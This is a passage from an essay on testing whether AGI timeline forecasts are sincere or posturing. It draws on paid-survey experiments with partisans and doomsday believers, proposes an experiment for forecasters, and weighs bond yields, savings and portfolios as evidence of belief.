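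Like the pessimist in a prepaid bet, the follower took money before the predicted end instead of a larger sum afterwards. But the larger sum was a gift he declined, so nobody had to trust him to repay anything. He also had no audience to persuade, unlike Colbourn, who bet partly to draw attention to the danger of AI.

Some features of the experiment make the 98.6% less certain. About half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Others refused because the task seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, but they were probably stricter believers than those who took part. Research ethics rules capped the offer at $500, and a larger sum might have tempted some followers. Since the group taught that salvation required complete faith, a follower with doubts might also have felt that circling $500 meant admitting those doubts to God. His choice would then overstate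 his credence, though his motive would hardly be to impress other people.

The most useful lesson for AGI is that people can sincerely hold beliefs that most outsiders find absurd. The claim that nobody could really expect AGI to end the world by 2030 is therefore a poor reason to suspect posturing.

The method would work less well on AGI forecasters, because few of them are 98.6% sure what will happen with AGI by a given date. A follower with a 50% credence would have asked for only $14, which is less than the average Adventist wanted, so an observer could easily mistake a moderate believer for someone who is merely impatient. The experiment worked with so few participants because the two groups were at opposite extremes.

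The followers' behavior after 21 May also bears on forecasters who keep moving their dates. Augenblick and colleagues read 1,538 messages from a public forum devoted to the prophecy. Two hours after the predicted start, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the event would begin at midnight in Jerusalem, and eight other posts endorsed it. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had left out daylight saving time. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. People who had been posturing would have had little reason to keep searching for errors in the date. A forecaster who replaces a missed AGI date with a new one may likewise have sincerely believed in both dates.

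### Paying Democrats and Republicans for correct answers

Posturing seems more likely in politics. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment has risen. They may believe different things, or they may be giving answers that make their party look good. Two groups of political scientists tested this by paying some respondents for correct answers.

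In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked respondents to national surveys in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president, about matters such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol. Time limits made it hard to look up the answers. An error that made the economy look too good counted as favouring Republicans, and one that made it look too bad counted as favouring Democrats. Among unpaid respondents who supported a party, 39.6% of answers were errors that favoured their own side and 28.1% were errors that favoured the other. The difference, 11.5 percentage points, was the paper's measure of bias. Paying $1 or $2 for each correct answer reduced it to 6.1 points.

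*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two similar experiments, which scored every answer from 0 to 1 and compared the average Democrat with the average Republican. The table combines the results of both research groups, with the second group's figures taken from a review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019). The two measures of the gap differ, so only the change within each row is comparable.

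| Experiment | Reward for a correct answer | Gap without reward | Gap with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 survey | $1 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 survey | $2 | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 survey | none, only an appeal for accuracy | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | lottery entry worth about 17 cents | 12 | 5 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | 10 cents to $1 | 15 | 6 |

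In the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues, paying $1 for a correct answer narrowed the partisan gap by 80%. Some respondents could also earn a smaller sum by saying they didn't know, and the share of "don't know" responses rose from 15% to 46%. When a correct answer earned $1 and "don't know" earned 33 cents, the gap disappeared. At those rates, guessing pays more on average only for someone who thinks they have more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Many partisans apparently had no firm belief about the facts and gave whatever answer suited their party.

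Some people who name a year for AGI may have no settled credence for their answer to match or contradict. For example, someone may say 2030 because his colleagues do. If payment made him think about the question for the first time and he changed his answer, a survey that only compares paid and unpaid dates would count him as insincere.

Rewards of a dollar or two had large effects partly because these respondents had little to lose by contradicting their party, since nobody they knew would see their answers. AI commentators' forecasts can affect their fees, jobs and friendships, so the same payment would probably not change what they say in public, though it might change what they say in private.

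Question wording may also matter. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the questions, the effect of the rewards and appeals fell by about half, though chance could explain the drop. Similarly, people may be more likely to defend a position when asked about "AGI" than when asked whether software will be able to file a company's tax return without help.

### Lying, biased thinking and pleasing the researcher

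A smaller partisan gap under payment does not prove that people were lying without it. Suppose a survey asks a Republican whether unemployment fell while Barack Obama was president. He may know that it fell but say that it rose, which Bullock and Lenz call cheerleading. Or he may be unsure, think first of bad news from those years, and sincerely conclude that it rose. Payment may change his answer in either case, by giving him a reason to tell the truth or to think harder. Bullock and Lenz concluded that experiments of this kind cannot distinguish the two explanations.

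In the 2008 survey, telling respondents that accurate answers were really important to the research worked about as well as paying them $2 an answer. This suggests that some of the change came from more careful thinking, since someone determined to mislead would have had no reason to comply with the appeal. But the effect may not be reliable, since Bullock and colleagues found no clear benefit from a brief appeal.

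Bullock and Lenz also describe a study that isolates lying better. Soon after Donald Trump's first inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people two photographs of crowds, one from Trump's inauguration and one from Obama's, and asked which contained more people. Obama's crowd was far larger, but 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Hillary Clinton voters chose the wrong photograph. Biased memory can hardly explain the difference, because respondents could see the answer in front of them. Researchers can't test AGI forecasts this way, because nobody can see the right answer.

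Payment can also introduce a new kind of insincerity, because respondents who want the money may give the answer they expect the researcher to consider correct, whatever they believe. If conservatives think professors are liberal, for example, they may give liberal answers when paid, and the gap between the parties will shrink without anyone becoming more honest.

Bullock and Lenz tested this objection with questions whose correct answers clearly favoured one party. If respondents were trying to please liberal researchers, payment should have had its largest effect when the answers favoured Democrats. Instead, it narrowed the gap by 7 points on those questions and by 12 points when the answers favoured Republicans. The comparison used only seven questions, but a study by Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood found a similar pattern.

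The objection that paid respondents guess the researcher's opinion is weaker for forecasts that events will settle. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 has no influence over next year's unemployment rate, so a respondent forecasting that rate gains nothing by guessing what the researcher thinks. The objection applies fully if the researcher also judges whether AGI has arrived. The respondent then earns most by predicting the researcher's verdict, which may depend on a definition of AGI that the respondent rejects.

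### Later studies that found less insincerity

Payment has had much less effect on some other political beliefs. Adam Berinsky offered some survey respondents the chance to finish five minutes early if they rejected the false rumour that Obama is a Muslim. According to Bullock and Lenz, 42% of Republicans given this offer still endorsed the rumour, compared with 44% of those without it. Berinsky also asked people only how many statements on a list they believed, so that nobody could tell which ones, and estimated belief in the rumour at 37%. Most Republicans who endorsed the rumour therefore seem to have meant it, unless five minutes was too little to change their answers.

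Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let respondents search for information before answering. They concluded that insincere cheerleading inflates the divide between the parties, but payment closed only about a third of the divide, according to Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*. Peterson said in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that larger penalties for wrong answers might close more of it on some topics.

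People seemed to have good reason to hold accurate beliefs about COVID-19, because a mistaken belief could make them seriously ill. Yet *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2022) concluded that partisan disagreements about the virus were genuine.

In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman reviewed this research and questioned how common insincere answers are. They were responding to the hopeful view, drawn from earlier experiments, that people who misreport facts in surveys still know the truth and can act on it. Graham and Yair (2023) took a middle position, writing that such insincerity is "not an all-or-nothing proposition", since robust evidence for it exists in some cases and not in others. In their own study, belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election was unusually sincere for a political falsehood.

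In two experiments on American partisans, payment cut the gap in answers about economic statistics by about half, but the chance to finish early barely affected professed belief in the rumour about Obama. Forecasts about AI could resemble either result, so a rate of insincerity measured in politics can't be applied to AGI.

### Forecasts that pay a year later

Questions about the future are the most similar to questions about AGI timelines. Rholes and Wabitsch asked Americans to predict inflation over the next 12 months, in September 2024 and again in March 2025, after Trump returned to office. About 1,000 people took part each time, and roughly half of those in the first survey came back for the second. Everyone got $2 immediately. A year later, some received a flat $4, while others received up to $10 depending on their accuracy. The researchers set the amounts so that participants could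 expect similar earnings under both payment schemes.

The table shows the average and median forecasts from March 2025. The unpaid group includes everyone whose reward did not depend on this forecast.

| | Average, unpaid | Average, paid | Median, unpaid | Median, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 14.9% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Republicans | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Before the election, under a Democratic president, Republicans were the ones predicting high inflation, and payment lowered their average forecast from 7.3% to 2.4%. In both surveys, payment most affected people whose party was out of power. Rholes and Wabitsch also compared the distributions of the two parties' answers by calculating how far answers would have to move, on average, for the distributions to match. Payment reduced this distance by 75% in the first survey and 66% in the second. They attribute most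 of the disagreement to "cheap talk", answers that people give because they lose nothing by answering falsely.

The prospect of $10 changed the median prediction among Democrats by only one percentage point in March 2025, so most of the fall in the average came from people who had predicted extremely high inflation. Some of them may have been protesting against Trump, and others may have had no idea what a normal inflation rate is until the money made them think about it.

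The political scientist Matthew Graham used a similar design to study views of the economy after a Trump election victory. He calls it "betting on the future" and prefers it because respondents can't look up answers that don't exist yet. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that he found no evidence of insincere answers. His result may differ from that of Rholes and Wabitsch because the questions were different. People seldom have to put a number on inflation, and a careless or angry respondent can easily write 50%.

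These two studies show that researchers can compare ordinary people's paid and unpaid forecasts, even when the outcome won't be known for a year. But the respondents had no public record on inflation to defend. An AI researcher who has told a conference to expect AGI by 2030 may want his private answer to match his talk, if only to feel consistent. He has also probably thought about the question for years, so if payment changed his answer, it would be harder to attribute the change to his thinking about the question for the first time.

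### A version for AGI forecasters

Graham (2026) reviewed two decades of research on insincere partisan answers and, according to PoliSciData, called for experiments that isolate why people give them. An experiment on AGI forecasters could do this by varying the audience as well as the payment.

The organiser would recruit researchers, company employees and commentators who have already stated a timeline in public. Each would give probabilities for about 20 events due within a year, such as a benchmark score or an unemployment rate. Some questions should describe events that people with short timelines expect, and others should describe events that people with long timelines expect. It would then be easy to spot a group that tended to give high or low probabilities whatever the question.

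The organiser would randomly choose which participants' answers to publish under their names and which to keep anonymous. Within each group, half would receive a flat fee and half a chance at a prize that grows with the accuracy of their forecasts. The organiser should not show participants a full table of payoffs, because seeing one led students in the Pittsburgh experiment to make more false reports.

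Suppose that people with short public timelines gave these average probabilities for a set of rapid advances:

| | Flat fee | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Published under their names | 60% | 56% |
| Anonymous | 45% | 41% |

The 15-point difference between the rows would be good evidence of posturing, since only the audience differs. The 4-point difference between the columns would more likely reflect careful thinking, since it is just as large when forecasts are private. If publication made no difference but payment lowered the average to 41% in both rows, that would suggest the forecasters were careless rather than insincere. The test is imperfect because people may also think harder, or become more cautious, when their names are on a forecast.

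Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points at the 5% significance level, if individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 100 per group. Few fields have that many prominent forecasters, so the organiser could have everyone answer half of the questions for a flat fee and half for a prize, then compare each person's answers under the two kinds of payment.

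These results would concern events due within a year. To test beliefs about AGI, the organiser could reuse the choice from 2011 and ask each person how much money they would want in three years instead of $100 today. Suppose people who consider AGI very unlikely by then ask for $150. Someone equally patient who gives AGI a 50% chance by then, and expects it to make money worthless, would ask for $300.

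As with a bet, the answer also depends on what money would be worth to the person after AGI. If the same forecaster expected a dollar to keep half its value, he would ask for only $200. If he expected to lose his job and value a dollar three times as much, he would ask for $75, which is less than people who doubt that AGI is coming would ask for. This problem did not arise with Camping's followers, because their doctrine said that money would be useless to both the saved and the damned.

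Borrowing would make these choices less revealing of belief, as it does in prepaid bets. A forecaster who can borrow at 10% a year should accept any later payment above $133 instead of $100 today, however sure he is of doom, because he can borrow $100 now and repay the loan from the later payment. Similarly, a calculating follower in 2011 would have taken the $500 cheque and promised the proceeds to a sceptical neighbour for $400 in cash. Hardly anyone thinks of this when the alternative is $5, but people who follow AI markets closely might well do so for larger sums.

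People who exaggerate would have the most reason to decline. If half of those invited declined, as happened outside Camping's Bible study, the average answers of the rest might look sincere even if posturing were common. The organiser could check whether those who declined had made bolder public forecasts than those who took part, but would still not know what those who declined privately believed.

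An individual's answers would be more revealing than the averages. A commentator who says 50% in public and 15% in a paid, anonymous survey about the same event has either changed his mind or been posturing. If he still says 50% in public and 15% in a second survey a month later, that would suggest posturing. But the organiser could not expose him without breaking the promise of anonymity, and few people would answer the next survey honestly after that.

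## Bond yields, investments and savings as evidence of belief

A survey can rarely pay a prominent AI forecaster enough to matter, but most forecasters already have much more at stake in their savings, debts and careers. Someone who expects AGI within five years has reasons to invest, save and borrow differently from someone who expects it in fifty. Bond and share prices, which are public, also depend on what investors expect.

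### Cowen's challenge

In October 2024 Tyler Cowen asked why people who expect an AI catastrophe were not "short the market", which means holding investments that gain when share prices fall. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he wrote that he had never met an effective altruist who understood finance as well as they understood other subjects. He listed replies he considered mistaken. Some people said they had already made money by buying Nvidia shares. Others asked what use money would be if the world was ending.

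The reply about Nvidia is only a partial answer. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* points out that buying Nvidia is a bet that AI will become powerful, not that it will be deadly. Cowen thinks such purchases reveal little, because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares.

Cowen disputed the claim that nobody can profit from the apocalypse in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), arguing that signs of trouble would come first and investors could profit then. He added that pessimists who expect no fall in share prices beforehand, even a partial one, must also expect that no future evidence will persuade any more investors. But new evidence might first persuade investors that AI is powerful, which would make them buy shares, and only later that it is dangerous. Strange Loop Canon's writer also doubted at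 first that nobody could trade on the catastrophe, but concluded that someone who expects it without warning has very little to bet on.

The journalist Tom Chivers gave another reason not to short the market in 2026. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, but he also sees a small but real chance that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen told people like Chivers to keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far "out of the money", which cost little and pay a lot if share prices collapse.

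Whether someone worried about AI should buy options that pay out in a crash depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon they expect it. Suppose $10,000 buys options that pay $300,000 if share prices halve within a year. A man who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years, and expects a crash to come first in half of those cases, thinks AI adds about 0.25 percentage points to the yearly risk of a crash. The options are therefore worth about $750 more to him than to someone who ignores AI, so he can sensibly decline if the seller charges a margin of $1,000. A woman who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe within four years, and also expects a crash first in half of those cases, should value the options at almost $19,000 more than someone who ignores AI. Not buying them is therefore harder to reconcile with her stated belief than with his.

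Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people who worry about AI have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia or options that pay if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it might then kill everyone, but only the first belief has much effect on what they should buy. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view is so hard to distinguish from optimism about AI. Their investments alone could distinguish them from people who think AI is a bubble, but not from people who think it is safe.

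### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon or to kill them. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), because borrowers have to offer more when people save less. Share prices are harder to interpret, since the risk of extinction lowers them while faster growth may raise them.

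A standard formula called the Ramsey rule, extended to include the risk of death, describes the effect:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and it equals 1 if a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With γ at 1, impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, would raise it to 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 13%.

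Investors who are unsure about AGI would demand much less interest. If they see a 20% chance that death or abundance will make a bond's repayment worthless to them, they will want it to repay 1.25 times as much (1/0.8) in the other futures. That adds about 2.3 percentage points to the annual rate over ten years, but only 0.8 over thirty. The table shows the resulting interest rates for a starting rate of 3%.

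| Chance that money becomes worthless before the bond pays | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. In their 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less. The table supports a weaker conclusion. If most investors saw an even chance of AGI making money worthless within a decade, interest rates would be far higher. But a 5% chance would be hard to detect, because government debt and central bank policy can easily move rates by half a point. Halperin says it would be hard to infer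 even 5% economic growth from interest rates.

The argument also depends on growth raising interest rates in practice. Chow and colleagues tested this with inflation-linked bonds from four countries and with inflation forecasts for 89 countries over 30 years. Long-term real rates were higher when people expected faster growth. These data cover ordinary changes in growth, however, and nobody has observed an economy growing at 30% a year.

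Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth gives a man ten times as many shirts, another dollar will be worth little to him, but if it produces an expensive drug that adds thirty healthy years to his life, he has a good reason to save for it. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues include an appendix on models like this, in which AI could leave interest rates flat or lower them. They also allow that AI could make people more uncertain about their future income, and so more eager to save.

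### Bond yields around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied how investors react to AI news by examining US government bond yields around each of 30 dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, from November 2022 to December 2025. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so yields fall when investors bid prices up.

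Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. In the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, the falls were statistically significant even after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, the corrected result was no longer significant.

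They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier or later. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13, and yields fell significantly only around the 17. An earlier version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi also found falling yields around releases in 2023 and 2024. The 16 release dates from 2025 more than doubled the sample, and yields followed a similar pattern that year when the median date moved earlier, which makes a fluke less likely.

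The direction is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if good news about AI makes investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. To explain the falls by growth alone, the average release would have had to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It would be odd for progress in AI to make investors that much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

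- AI may enrich people who own risky investments while threatening the wages of people who buy safe bonds. The bond buyers then save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large share of any extra income and put some of it into bonds. This account, by Ricardo Caballero, is compatible with most people expecting to be better off.
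- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Howard Kung and colleagues propose. The price of insurance against a US default did not follow a clear pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether investors had simply changed their minds about the chance that money will become worthless. For example, two bonds that pay out on the same day, one of which adjusts for inflation, might cost 40 and 60 cents. If investors come to see a 20% chance of extinction or limitless abundance before that day instead of 10%, each bond is useful in 80% of futures instead of 90%. Both prices then fall by a ninth, to about 36 and 53 cents, and their ratio stays the same. In the real data the ratio changed, especially for bonds with many years to run. Changing fears of extinction or hopes of abundance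 can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were merely less impressive than the others, since Metaculus users still became slightly more confident on average around them that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

The study is good evidence that some investors take AI seriously enough to trade on it, but poor evidence about what they expect. Under the Ramsey rule, a fall in yields would mean that investors had become less convinced of explosive growth, while in Maresca's model it could mean they had become more convinced.

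The rise in interest rates since 2020 also does not show that investors now believe in short timelines. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used four estimates of the natural rate, which is the real interest rate after temporary shocks have passed. By many estimates, this rate has risen by about one percentage point. But their four estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total across the three-day periods around AI releases. This study is not independent of Andrews and Farboodi's, because Christensen and Rudebusch followed them in using model releases as AI news.

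Corporate spending gives a different impression. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Executives who approve such spending probably expect AI to be very profitable. But they are spending mostly other people's money, and they may also be building data centres for fear of falling behind rivals. AI could also earn enough to pay for the data centres without coming close to AGI.

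### Saving less and borrowing more

A forecaster's saving and borrowing might seem more revealing. A reader of Strange Loop Canon reasoned that people who expect AI to bring either death or great riches should stop saving for retirement and borrow as much as they can. He had met people who proudly said they had stopped saving because of AGI, but he also noted that people have always found thin excuses for not saving.

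People who expect AGI to make money useless should save less for retirement, but the effect is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a woman would save 15% of her income for retirement if she ignored AI, has no other pension, and values a dollar half as much when she is twice as rich. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that money will be useless to her by the time she retires, she should still save about 12%. She should save 8% if she puts the chance at 50%, and 2% if she puts it at 90%. If she also fears that AI will take her job before then, she may need to save more than 15%. A forecaster could therefore have a large pension fund and still sincerely believe there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

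Caplan makes a similar point about debt. When he announced his bet with Colbourn, he wrote that he had never met an AI doomer "who claimed to be massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and that people who took their own pessimism seriously obviously would. He is right that someone sure of doom should borrow, but whether someone less certain should borrow depends on the interest rate.

Suppose a man expects to earn the same amount in each of the next two five-year periods, can borrow at 10% a year above inflation, and values money as the woman does. If he is certain to survive, he should save. If there is a 30% chance that everyone dies after the first five years, he should still not borrow. At 50% he should borrow about five months' pay, and at 90% almost two and a half years' pay. Caplan's observation is therefore a problem for people who say that doom by the early 2030s is nearly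 certain, but not for those who put it at 30%.

Even a confident pessimist may find it hard to borrow so much. Lenders limit loans according to income, and most personal loans require monthly repayments from the start. Someone who borrows $50,000 over five years at 12% pays about $1,112 a month. If the world ends after three years, she will have repaid about $40,000. A loan that postpones all repayment, like the prepaid bets described earlier, would suit her better, but few lenders offer one without collateral.

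A pessimist can also have good reasons to plan for survival. His financial planning matters only in futures where he survives, and in those he would have to repay his debts. He may want savings in case he is wrong, or to support his family if AI brings mass unemployment instead of extinction. Bankruptcy would also damage his credibility if he hopes to influence how people handle AI. But someone who only pretends to be a pessimist could give the same reasons, so an observer can learn very little from an ordinary level of debt.

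### Careers and investment funds

Halperin noted that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers in the belief that another industrial revolution is near. A career is a large stake, but a job at an AI company also pays well, so someone who thought AGI was 40 years away could have taken one for the money. Yglesias says that, financially, he regrets not taking the advice to get a job at Anthropic and collect shares.

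Career choices are stronger evidence of belief when they involve a sacrifice that makes sense only on a short timeline. An example is a student who abandons a six-year medical course because she expects AI to replace doctors before she qualifies. But if she leaves for a highly paid job at an AI start-up, the salary could explain her decision equally well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and then founded a hedge fund to invest on his views about AI. Managing money based on a forecast gives a person a strong reason to get it right, but also a reason to make it exciting. A manager who charges 2% a year on $1 billion of clients' money would collect $20 million annually before anyone knew whether he was right about AGI. His own savings are better evidence of what he believes if he has put most of them into the fund and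 cannot withdraw them quickly.

A fund's profits would not prove that its manager's AGI forecast was right. An investor who bought Nvidia in 2022 because he expected AGI by 2025 made a lot of money even though his forecast was wrong.

### Market prices and disclosed portfolios

Bond yields could not show whether any one speaker was sincere, even if economists agreed on how to interpret them. The US government has borrowed tens of trillions of dollars, so the price of its bonds would not noticeably change if Kokotajlo sold every one he owned. An observer would see the same yield whether or not he meant his forecasts. The gap between his forecasts and the yield shows at most that he disagrees with other investors, which he could do sincerely.

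An investor who expects AGI sooner than the market does might bet on higher interest rates. If the real rate rises from 3% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value, and anyone who has bet against it gains. But the bet only helps him if the rate rises while he can still use the money. If other investors remain unconvinced until AGI arrives, he loses money every year and may never make a profit. So he might refuse the trade even if his belief is sincere and correct.

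A disclosed portfolio at least reflects the choices of the person whose belief is in question. It is stronger evidence of that belief if the same investments would cost more to someone who was only posturing. Suppose a commentator says there is a 50% chance that AI shares will triple by 2030, but privately agrees with the market that the chance is 20%. He can buy options for $20,000 that pay $100,000 if the shares triple. By his private estimate, he would break even on average, though he would bear the risk of losing the $20,000. If he instead staked $50,000 on a bet at his announced odds, with the same $100,000 pot, he would expect to lose $30,000.

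Cowen has a point when he says that short positions reveal more than long ones. Someone who bets $100,000 against the stock market gives up the return that shares usually earn. If that return is 5% a year above inflation, a person with no special opinion about AI would expect the position to cost about $5,000 a year. But the test suits only people who expect share prices to fall, and Yglesias's acquaintances expect them to rise.

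Disclosure also has to cover all of a person's positions. Noah Smith's hedged bets showed how one position can cancel another, and a commentator who discloses his AI shares may have bet against them in a different account. Large US fund managers must file quarterly lists of the American shares and options they hold, but these lists leave out short sales, so managers could look much more optimistic about AI than they are.

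Changes in a forecaster's portfolio are better evidence of her beliefs than a single snapshot. If she moves her median AGI date from 2045 to 2030 and cuts her pension contributions the same month, then restores them when she revises the date to 2040, her forecasts are probably guiding her decisions. The evidence is stronger if she never meant to publish her accounts and disclosed them only because a government job required it.
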